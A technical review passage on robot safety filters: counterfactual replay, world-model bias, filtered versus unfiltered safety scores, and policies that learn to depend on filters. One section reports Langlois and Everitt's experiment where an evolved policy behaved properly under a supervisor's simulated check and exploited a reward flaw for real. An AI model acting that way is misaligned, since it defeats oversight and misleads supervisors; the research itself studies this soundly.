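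From 2014, the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, required companies to report each year how often their safety drivers took over because of a technology failure or other concern. New rules approved in April 2026 end that requirement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* states that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

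Waymo's 99.9% figure supports the decision to drop the raw count, but the new category may exclude too much. The simulated software may have been working as designed in the four cases where it turned across a passing car, so a takeover that prevented a collision might not count as a response to a system failure.

In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied takeovers by safety drivers sitting in cars that other people drove remotely from a control centre. They excluded takeovers caused by other road users or technical failures, which left 183 over 14,292 km. They then used video to sort these by cause, with categories such as leaving the lane or braking too late for a sign. This identifies the remote drivers' errors but does not show how many would have ended in a collision.

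Comparing the danger before and after a takeover doesn't answer that question either. Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, Wang and Zhou found that 78.5% reached a lower time to collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because the cars were already closing, braking takes time to work, and the gap might have shrunk further if the system had stayed on.

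### Why an arm is harder to replay than a car

Unlike a record of human takeovers, a robot arm's log can contain the exact proposed action and the exact step at which the filter intervened. The evaluator can rebuild the scene in a simulator, using measured positions, masses and friction. The evaluator first replays the executed actions and adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the recorded run. If it cannot, there is little reason to trust its estimate of what would have happened without the filter. The evaluator then restarts the policy at the intervention with the filter off.

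Contact makes this harder for robot arms than for cars. Waymo's simulator mainly had to predict motion up to the first touch, and an overlap between two vehicles was clearly a potential violation. An arm has to touch things to do its job, so the simulator must predict how hard the arm pushes and how far objects move. Both depend on friction and stiffness, which a camera can't measure directly. The margins are also much smaller. In Bolla's simulations, position errors of about 3 mm removed most of a filter's safety gain on one set of tasks.

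In grasping, a slight difference in grip force or finger position may decide whether a bowl stays in the gripper or falls, so a small error in the reconstructed state can reverse the result. Deformable objects are even harder to reconstruct. A towel can fold in countless ways, and the camera can't see inside the folds, whereas a few numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup.

The policy's recorded camera images can also be hard to reuse in simulation. Waymo could feed recorded sensor data back into its software because a car's simulated path briefly stays close to its real one. But a camera on a robot arm's wrist moves with every action, so the recorded images stop matching the simulation soon after the proposed action replaces the executed one. The simulator must then generate new images, and the policy may respond differently to those than to real ones.

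### World models as counterfactual predictors

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a machine's sensors will record after a given action, often as video. It learns from recorded data, so nobody has to build each scene by hand. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes running robot policies through whole episodes in such a model, partly to test their safety. Waymo has also built a world model for driving. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), robotics professor Missy Cummings objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and warns that companies are not doing enough testing.

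Even a realistic prediction may answer the wrong question. Suppose a car comes out of a side street just after an automated car brakes. An evaluator asks what would have happened if the automated car had accelerated instead. A standard world model receives only the video from before the braking and the alternative action, so it may generate a plausible future in which the side street stays empty. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, write the difference as

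*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′) versus *p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺),

where *H* is the shared history, *a*′ the alternative action and *F*⁺ what the camera recorded afterwards. The first is a prediction of what tends to follow such an action. The second is the counterfactual, *Y*ₐ′, for this particular episode, and it requires *F*⁺.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in a driving simulator, where they could run the same world under both actions. A score of 0 meant that the predicted video resembled a world without the event, and 1 meant that it matched the true counterfactual. Across 186 cases, two world models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 on average. The researchers then built a 3D reconstruction of the scene from the recorded continuation, moved it into the new camera view and let the same models fill in the rest. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The predictions covered only one second, and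 the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test did not cover how other drivers would react.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a related limit: when a hidden disturbance affects the outcome, a world model trained only on what happened can't answer a counterfactual question by itself, however much data it has. The paper's remedy is to correct the prediction with the observed outcome:

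counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the alternative action − prediction for the executed action).

Suppose the model predicts that a boat's executed action will leave it 2.0 m from a pier, but a hidden current leaves it 1.2 m away, 0.8 m closer than predicted. For the alternative action, the model predicts a clearance of 0.5 m. Subtracting the same 0.8 m gives a corrected estimate of −0.3 m, which means a collision. In four simulators, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it.

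The correction assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, which is probably untrue when a filter prevents a contact. If the filter stops the gripper before it touches a glass, the recording contains no information about how the glass would have slid or tipped. The glass's unknown friction affects the outcome of the proposed action but not the executed one, so subtracting the two predictions can't reveal it. *WhatIf* (2026), which develops counterfactual world models for manipulation, notes that ordinary world models often generalise poorly when mass, friction or contact patterns differ from the training data.

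World models also tend to predict success. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models starting images and actions recorded from real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They then compared the predictions with what happened. Some predicted videos reproduced the arm's motion accurately but got the physical outcome wrong. In one, the model showed a successful grasp where the real gripper had missed the fruit. This test was easier than a counterfactual one because the actions had actually been carried out.

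In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the actions in successful demonstrations partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and executed the altered actions from the same starting arrangement. On 484 simulated attempts that failed, a world model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success about 80% of the time. On a real Franka arm moving a cup, the rate was 90% over 30 evaluations for a model fine-tuned only on successes. Training on the altered attempts reduced that rate to 33% for one model and 40% for another.

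Those errors concern task success, but a similar bias about spills or dropped objects would hide violations and make a policy look safer than it is. Reducing the optimism isn't enough, because the model can become too pessimistic. On LIBERO-10, the retrained model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. If a model were that pessimistic about safety, it would badly overcount violations.

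The usual validation can miss such errors. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes correlating policies' predicted success rates with their real ones. Suppose three policies have real violation rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and a world model predicts 5%, 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, but the model predicts only half as many violations as occur. Counting prevented violations therefore requires checking individual episodes.

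### Physical trials with soft obstacles or reduced speed

Xu and colleagues' real-arm trials come close to a physical counterfactual because they execute different actions from the same starting arrangement. An evaluator can adapt this method to safety by making the unfiltered run harmless. The robot starts from the original arrangement and repeats the recorded actions up to the first intervention. The evaluator checks that the objects are in their logged positions, then lets the policy continue without the filter. Several trials are necessary because no one can reset the scene perfectly.

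A foam copy of the glass with the same shape and colour looks nearly the same to the policy and lets the evaluator count contacts safely. It can't show whether a real glass would have broken or how far it would have slid. A weighted copy with the right friction can help estimate how far the glass would slide, but the contact force will still differ.

Reducing the speed keeps the real object but changes the conditions under which the policy acts. At half speed, the arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy. If the policy still receives images at the same rate, it gets twice as many per centimetre of travel and has more chances to correct itself. A slow trial can therefore miss a collision that would have happened at full speed. Anything else that moves, such as a conveyor belt, would have to slow down too.

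Physical trials are too slow to repeat for every intervention, but a sample of them can correct a simulated count. Suppose a simulator replays 400 interventions and predicts a collision in 40. In physical trials, a collision occurs in 16 of 20 cases where the simulator predicted one and in 1 of 20 cases where it predicted none. The corrected estimate is 40 × 0.8 + 360 × 0.05 = 50 collisions. Of these, 18 come from the cases with no predicted collision. That number is very uncertain because, with 1 collision in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. Most further trials should therefore test interventions for which the simulator predicted no collision.

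## How much can a filtered safety score hide?

Several recent papers add a safety filter to a VLA trained without one and use the unfiltered policy as the baseline. Their results show that a policy can get a perfect safety score with the filter even if it would collide every time without it.

### InteR-VLA's runs with and without the filter

Huang and colleagues tested their training method, InteR-VLA, on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, and in every run an obstacle stood on the shortest path to the goal. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs per condition. They counted a run as safe if it had no collisions.

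The filter follows the design that *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed for VLAs. An object detector finds the obstacle in a camera image, and depth readings give its position and shape. The software encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and a control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations. The first 50 were the same for every policy, and the other 150 came from one of three sets:

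- **Normal:** obstacles stood on the table but not in the way, and the demonstrator took the direct path.
- **Diverse:** there were no obstacles, and the demonstrator took curved paths or paths offset to the left or right.
- **Multi:** an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side.

These are the results for the policies trained on Normal demonstrations:

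| Task | VLA | Safe runs, no filter | Safe runs, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | π0.5 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sponge | GR00T N1.5 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

All 80 unfiltered runs contained a collision, and none of the 80 filtered runs did. The policies had seen the same types of obstacle in training but had never needed to avoid one. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, similarly found that training on obstacle-free demonstrations made policies better at their tasks but left their collision rates high.

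### Three policies with the same filtered score

Huang and colleagues also tested the π0.5 policies trained on Diverse and Multi demonstrations on the sponge task without the filter. The table adds the Normal policy for comparison. The 95% confidence intervals are exact binomial intervals, based on an assumed 20 runs per condition, as in the main experiment.

| Demonstrations | Obstacles | Safe with filter | Safe without filter | 95% interval without filter |
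|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0–17% |
| Diverse | Familiar | 100% | 80% | 56–94% |
| Multi | Familiar | 100% | 65% | 41–85% |
| Diverse | Unfamiliar | 100% | 50% | 27–73% |
| Multi | Unfamiliar | 100% | 35% | 15–59% |

With the filter on, the safety score does not distinguish between these policies. Without the filter, the Normal policy collided in every run and the Diverse policy in one run out of five. The filtered scores are also uncertain, because 20 safe runs out of 20 are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 17%.

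Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if two conditions had the same true rate. With familiar obstacles, that probability is below 0.01% when the Normal policy is compared with either of the others, so the filter hid a real difference in safety.

The gap between Diverse and Multi is much less certain. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 48% of the time for familiar obstacles (16 safe runs against 13) and 52% of the time for unfamiliar ones (10 against 7). Pooling the two settings gives 26 safe runs against 20 and a probability of about 26%, so the data can't show which policy is safer. If the true rates of safe runs were 80% and 65%, an evaluator would need about 140 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

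Unfamiliar obstacles probably did make the unfiltered policies less safe. Neither policy's results are convincing alone, but together the policies had 29 safe runs out of 40 with familiar obstacles and 17 out of 40 with unfamiliar ones. If familiarity made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The filtered score didn't reflect the drop because it stayed at 100%.

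The filter itself clearly helps in three of the four Diverse and Multi conditions. In the fourth, the Diverse policy with familiar obstacles, the increase from 16 safe runs without the filter to 20 with it could still be chance (11%).

The policy trained to avoid obstacles did no better than the one that never saw any. Chance could explain the ranking, or the Diverse policy may often take an offset path and miss the obstacle without reacting to it. Removing the obstacle and checking how often the arm still passes through its location would help test the second explanation. Huang and colleagues report safety scores but not task success for these unfiltered runs, so it is unclear how many of the safe runs also completed the task.

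### One policy with several filters on SafeLIBERO

Evaluators can do many more runs in simulation. Hu, Liu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The obstacle is near the target object at Level I and blocks the robot's path at Level II. Each task has 50 arrangements per level, which gives 1,600 episodes.

Their filter, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle and then keeps the gripper away from it. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes for π0.5 from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the policy controlled only the gripper's position and not its rotation, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Parts of the arm that the filter does not protect also occasionally hit things.

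Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA, their whole-arm filter, on the same tasks. It raised collision avoidance for π0.5 from 23.1% to 91.2%, with 95% margins of 2.1 and 1.4 points. In their tests, the VLSA filter reached 73.0% under the same conditions, and a version of VLPSA that ignored held objects reached 76.7%. The policy was the same each time, so the 18-point spread between the filtered scores comes entirely from the filters.

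Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Wilkinson and colleagues ran the controllers at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz, told the VLSA filter which object was the obstacle, and changed the rules for detecting collisions. They ignored contact between the simulator's simplified shapes if the visible objects did not touch and the obstacle did not move.

*Your Model Already Knows* tested a filter called KNOWS, which uses the VLA's internal attention to work out which object the robot is reaching for. Averaged over the static scenes, collisions fell from 82% of episodes to 27%. But the filter changed which scenes looked most dangerous:

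| Task group and level | Collisions without filter | Collisions with KNOWS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Level I | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, Level I | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| Object, Level II | 72.0% | 17.5% |
| Goal, Level II | 64.5% | 41.0% |

Without a filter, π0.5 collided most often in the Goal scenes at Level I and least often in those at Level II. Adding KNOWS reversed the order. An evaluator who saw only the filtered results might collect new training data for the Level II scenes, although the policy itself was more dangerous at Level I. The filtered rates depend partly on which hazards KNOWS handles well. For example, it protects only the gripper, so the forearm may still hit an obstacle.

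### An undertrained driving policy with no collisions

In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) challenged their filter with a policy they had deliberately not trained well enough to stay reliably within the road boundaries. The policy drove a small simulated car through four road layouts, with five 30-second runs on each.

The car had no collisions when the filter was on, but without it averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 per run in the four layouts. That is 364 collisions in ten minutes of driving, or one every 1.6 seconds.

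The unfiltered count depends partly on the simulation's rules. After each collision, the software put the car back on a random route at a random position and speed, which gave it another chance to collide. The filter accounted for only road boundaries, so the result does not cover collisions with other vehicles. Still, with the filter on, this policy scored as well as a well-trained driving policy could have.

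The paper shows how the filter behaves in 16 selected moments, and the filter is active in half of them. The paper doesn't report how often the filter intervened overall or whether the car still made useful progress along its route. An intervention rate would have helped, because a filter that prevents a collision every second or two must be correcting the policy often.

### What the papers report

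*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) is one of the few papers that give an intervention rate for a VLA. Its filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm, and changes the policy's action on about a quarter of time steps. The table compares this paper with the others. For Tabbara and colleagues, the table shows results for their general filter with exact object positions and scripted controllers. A dash means the paper's results do not include the quantity.

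| Study | Collision-free without filter | Collision-free with filter | Task success, without → with | Intervention rate | Correction size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Normal policies | 0% | 100% | 45% → 23% | – | – |
| VLSA, full actions | 17% | 69% | 58% → 68% | – | – |
| KNOWS, static obstacles | 18% | 73% | 56% → 69% | – | – |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | 24% | 73% | 69% → 69% | – | – |
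| VLPSA | 23% | 91% | 49% → 56% | – | – |
| Agarwal, static obstacles | 17% | 73% | 60% → 60% | About 25% | – |
| Xu, Che and Alrifaee | 7.0–28.6 collisions per run | No collisions | – | – | – |
| Tabbara and colleagues, moving a block | 24% | 54% | 100% → 60% | 9% | – |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping a table | 16% | 52% | 62% → 9% | 19% | – |

All of these papers report safety without the filter, so readers can see that the base policy is dangerous. But only two give an intervention rate and none gives the average size of a correction, so readers learn little about how the filter achieved its result.

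SafeLIBERO's standard measures, which are collision avoidance, task success and the number of time steps, contribute to this gap. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same three. Most of these filters already compute both the proposed and the executed action, so recording the difference would take little extra work.

### Task failure after interventions

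A filtered run still provides information about the policy, especially about how well it performs when the filter corrects its actions. Huang and colleagues found that π0.5 trained on Normal demonstrations completed 15 of 40 tasks without the filter and only 2 of 40 with it. They attribute the drop to corrections that pushed the arm into positions the demonstrations barely covered.

More varied demonstrations largely solved the problem. With the filter on, π0.5's success at the sponge task rose from 5% with Normal demonstrations to 65% with Diverse and 75% with Multi. At the drawer task, it rose from 5% with Normal to 75% with Diverse and 90% with Multi. The total number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from their variety. Experience from one task also helped with the other. Replacing half of the drawer demonstrations with Multi demonstrations of the sponge task raised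 success at the drawer task from 5% to 65% with the filter on.

Twenty runs are enough to detect these differences, but they reflect how well the policies recover, not how dangerous they are. On the sponge task, Multi had slightly higher task success than Diverse with the filter and slightly lower safety without it. Neither gap is statistically convincing, but the example shows why filtered task success can't be used as a measure of unfiltered safety.

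The SafeLIBERO papers describe similar failures. AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, and π0.5 then behaved erratically. With VLPSA, task success in the Object scenes fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of the Object scene failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then reached for an object the filter blocked it from touching. The filter prevented a collision but also exposed a mistake in the policy's choice of object.

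Action chunks can make recovery harder. As Agarwal points out, the policy does not observe the filter's corrections until it starts its next chunk. If the filter moves the gripper sideways on the second of ten actions, the remaining eight still follow a plan made for the old position.

An average success rate can hide these failures, because preventing collisions also helps with some tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues found that unfiltered robots often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target object. Agarwal's results make it possible to separate the two effects. The table divides the 1,600 static episodes by outcome, using the version of the filter that does not track moving obstacles:

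| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task completed, collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task not completed, no collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Task not completed, collision | 38.5% | 16.5% |

Overall task success hardly changed, from 60.0% to 61.6%, but the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Those episodes count as safe, though in many of them the robot may have got stuck.

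The remaining collisions were also milder, with median obstacle displacement falling from 148 mm to 33 mm. A yes-or-no collision score doesn't show this improvement, because any displacement of more than about 1 mm counts as a collision.

### Is the filtered score the right measure?

These papers aim to evaluate a policy and filter together, so the filtered score is the right measure for them. Huang and colleagues say the demonstrations are meant to keep the policy competent after a correction, and the filter to keep it safe. They removed the filter to test whether their demonstrations could replace it, and concluded that the demonstrations could not.

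Even as a measure of the combined system, a filtered score may not hold in other conditions. *Your Model Already Knows* tested a filter that locates the obstacle only once, at the start of the episode. In the Goal scenes at Level I, it cut π0.5's collision rate from 95.0% to 9.0%. When obstacles moved during the episode, the filter kept using their original positions, and the collision rate was 90.5% with the filter and 90.0% without it.

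Agarwal found a less obvious failure of the same kind. In six of 624 episodes with a moving obstacle, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as when the filter received a corrected description, so the average didn't show the problem. When Agarwal's filter can't find an action that satisfies its constraints, it sends the policy's proposed action unchanged.

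In such cases, the outcome depends on what the policy does without the filter's help. If the detector in Huang and colleagues' setup missed a familiar obstacle on the way to the sponge, the Normal policy would probably hit it and the Diverse policy probably would not. The two policies have identical filtered safety scores, so an operator could learn of this difference only from the unfiltered runs.

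## Do policies trained behind a safety filter come to depend on it?

In the VLA experiments above, researchers added the filter after training, so the policies could not adapt to it. Other robot policies learn with a filter already running, usually because trial and error would otherwise damage the machine. Such a policy may come to depend on the filter and become less safe or less successful at its task without it. This happens often, but not always, in experiments. Penalising the policy during training for proposing unsafe actions usually reduces the dependence.

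### How a filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for setting down a bowl and -10 for knocking over the glass beside it. If the filter shortens a 2 cm step towards the glass to 0.5 cm, the policy receives the same reward as if it had proposed 0.5 cm. Training therefore does not favour the more careful proposal, which is the obstacle to learning that Cao and colleagues describe.

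The filter can even make unsafe proposals more rewarding than safe ones. Suppose the longest safe step varies between 0.3 and 0.8 cm, and the filter measures the distance to the glass more precisely than the policy can. A policy that has to be safe on its own can never propose more than 0.3 cm, but one that always proposes 2 cm gets the longest safe step every time because the filter shortens its proposals. The second policy finishes sooner, so training that rewards speed will favour it, even though it would hit the glass on its first step without the filter.

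### Modified-action decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides a general theory of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. An MDP assumes that the environment receives the action the policy chose. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action MDP drops that assumption and adds a function *P*_A(*u* | π, *s*), the probability that the robot executes action *u* in state *s* when its policy is π.

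They call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For a filter *F* that always treats the same proposal in the same way, the two are related by

*P*_A(*u* | π, *s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*), summed over all proposals *a* with *F*(*s*, *a*) = *u*.

If the virtual policy proposes a 2 cm move with probability 0.7 and a 0.5 cm move with probability 0.3, and the filter sends 0.5 cm in both cases, the empirical policy moves 0.5 cm with probability 1. The definition also covers damaged motors and supervisors who inspect a whole policy before letting it act.

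In an ordinary MDP, several training objectives lead to the same optimal behaviour. With modified actions, they can lead to different policies.

Reward maximisation selects the policy with the highest total reward, even if a filter changes the policy's proposed actions before the robot moves. One example is evolution strategies, which test many variants of a policy and move towards the best-scoring ones. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the environment with the modification in place, so the policy adapts to the filter. When the filter turns several proposals into the same motion, they all earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the policy will propose. Its behaviour without the filter could therefore be safe or dangerous.

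Bellman-optimal learning estimates the value *Q* of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that could follow:

*Q*(*s*, *u*) = *r*(*s*, *u*) + γ E[max over *u*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *u*′)].

The policy then chooses the action with the highest value. Q-learning is the standard algorithm of this kind. Because *P*_A does not appear in the equation, the solution is the best policy for the environment without the filter.

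A policy that ignores the filter is safe on its own only if the reward penalises violations. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for pushing straight past a glass, which breaks it, and 0.8 for going around. With a penalty of 10 for breaking the glass, pushing earns −9, so the Bellman-optimal policy goes around with or without a filter. Without that penalty, pushing earns more than going around, so the policy always proposes it. The filter blocks it each time, but the robot breaks the glass the first time it runs without the filter.

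Even with a good reward, the filter can prevent Q-learning from finding this solution. The convergence proof requires the robot to execute every action in every state over and over, so it does not apply when a filter always blocks the push. The estimated value of pushing then never changes, so the policy learns to go around if that value starts at 0 but proposes pushing forever if it starts at 2. If a neural network estimates the values, the estimate for pushing depends instead on how the network generalises from other actions.

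The result also depends on which action the software records. The proof assumes that Q-learning learns from the executed action. If the software records the proposed action instead, the filter becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it too. Knowing which algorithm trained a policy is therefore not enough to predict whether the policy will come to depend on the filter.

Some policies learn to avoid intervention. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a policy could do a task in simulation or for real, either properly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before any real attempt, a supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the attempt if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning produced a policy that tried to exploit the flaw for real, and the supervisor stopped it. The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved properly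 in simulation and exploited the flaw for real, again in all 100 runs.

Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning policy arguably preferable, although it earns less reward, because its failure is obvious to the supervisor. An intervention log would show the same difference, with many entries for the Q-learning policy and none for the evolved policy.

### Choosing what to record

During training, the software records each step's state, action, reward and next state. When a filter has changed the action, the designer must decide which action to store and whether to adjust the reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options. The table applies them to the policy that proposes 2 cm and the filter that sends 0.5 cm.

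| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | What it implies about proposing 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2 cm | Reward for the 0.5 cm step | As good as proposing 0.5 cm |
| Executed action | 0.5 cm | Reward for the 0.5 cm step | Nothing |
| Proposed action with penalty | 2 cm | The same reward minus a penalty | Worse than proposing 0.5 cm |
| Both | 2 cm and 0.5 cm, in separate records | Penalty on the 2 cm record only | Worse than proposing 0.5 cm |

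Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, and two types of filter. One replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones, and the other made the smallest safe correction. With both filters, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate. That reward was also higher than the average for policies trained without a filter.

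Recording the executed action, alone or as part of "both", improved performance with the smallest-correction filter but reduced it with the replacement filter. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement moves the action further from what the policy would have chosen. This matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which are designed for training data from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can also learn from actions from other sources. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

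These intervention rates come from runs with the filter on, so a low rate suggests less dependence but doesn't prove it. Without the filter, a policy that needs correction on 1% of steps may crash in every episode if those steps are the ones beside an obstacle.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other environments a constant penalty may need tuning, or may lead the policy to collect reward in unintended ways. The policy is also penalized for safe proposals if the filter often refuses them, as Mootz and colleagues' filters did.

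A similar choice arises when a VLA learns by imitating demonstrations recorded with a filter active. Suppose a person pushes the joystick towards the glass and the filter shortens the motion. A VLA trained on the joystick command learns to make the unsafe request, while one trained on the executed action learns the shortened motion. The shortened motion is safer to imitate, but the data still contain no example of a person choosing to slow down.

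### 880 policies tested with and without the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test of dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is their term for a safety filter. They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. They then ran each trained policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

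The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit depended on distance, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. These are the success rates for policies trained with PPO and a filter that simulates a backup controller and switches to it when necessary:

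| Task | Interventions penalised in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On the pendulum, these policies showed no dependence on the filter because safe behaviour already earned more reward. Each episode ended when the pendulum tilted more than 1 radian, and the reward was highest when it stood upright. By the end of training, the filter never intervened, so removing it made no difference.

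But on the same task, a PPO policy trained on executed actions became severely dependent on the filter. The filter intervened about 28 times per 200-step episode, and without it the pendulum passed the limit after 65 steps on average. SAC, also trained on executed actions, did no worse without the filter, which supports Krasowski and colleagues' advice.

### Did the filter cause the dependence?

In 2D docking without a penalty, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when Hamilton and colleagues switched off the filter. The policies therefore needed the filter, but showing that training behind it caused this need requires a comparison with policies trained without one. The table shows all five training methods for this task and filter, and its last column counts the time steps in violation.

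| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| No filter, violations penalised | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Filter, interventions penalised | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |

Switching off the filter cost the filter-trained policies 58 percentage points, but it also cost the policies that had never trained with a filter 47 points. The part of the drop that training with the filter might explain is the difference between them:

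learned dependence = (drop for filter-trained policies) − (drop for policies trained without a filter).

The difference here is 11 points, well within the variation between groups of runs. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new unfiltered group to compare with each of their four filters. These four groups had the same training method and faced the same 2D task without a filter, yet their average success rates were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. The filter-trained policies' success rate of 0.34 is in the middle of that range.

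The policies trained with the filter were therefore not clearly worse than policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, but they were far worse than policies penalised for violations during training.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that chance, through the random seed, determines whether a policy becomes dependent on the filter. They base this partly on the large standard deviations in their results. However, the standard deviation for success is not evidence of differences between seeds, because any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47. It would be the same whether three or four policies always succeed and the rest always fail, or all ten succeed about a third of the time. Separate results for each seed would distinguish these cases. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,000 test episodes come from only ten trained policies.

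### Why the penalty worked in 3D but not in 2D

One possible reason is the size of the penalties. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each step with an intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In 2D, the filter kept the craft from incurring the larger penalty. The penalised policies triggered about 108 interventions per episode, for a penalty of about 0.1 against a total reward of about 2, which gave them little incentive to reduce interventions.

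In 3D, policies trained without a penalty had an average total of −33 with the filter on, and about 150 interventions at 0.001 each explain very little of that. The craft was probably exceeding the speed limit despite the filter. If so, penalised training in 3D also included the larger penalty for speeding, and it produced policies that almost never needed correcting. A policy can learn to avoid speeding if the filter lets some of it happen and the policy is penalised for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because some penalised policies in 2D still depended on smallest-correction filters that seem to have let the larger penalty through.

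Success rates can also hide a policy's reliance on the filter to prevent unsafe behaviour. With a different switching filter, 2D policies trained without a penalty for interventions succeeded in 85% of episodes with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per episode, about two-thirds of all steps. Penalising interventions cut this to about one step and raised success without the filter to 89%.

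The clearest harm occurred in the 3D spacecraft task, where one filter intervened on nearly every step, so the policy's own actions almost never reached the spacecraft. Without the filter, policies trained with it failed in all 1,000 episodes, while policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded in about a quarter.

### Filter-only training in CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues designed their method to make the filter unnecessary after training. In Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, a control barrier function both corrects the policy's actions in training and adds a term to its reward. In the notation used for barrier functions earlier, that term is

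min(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*, 0) + exp(−|*a* − *u*|²/σ²) − 1,

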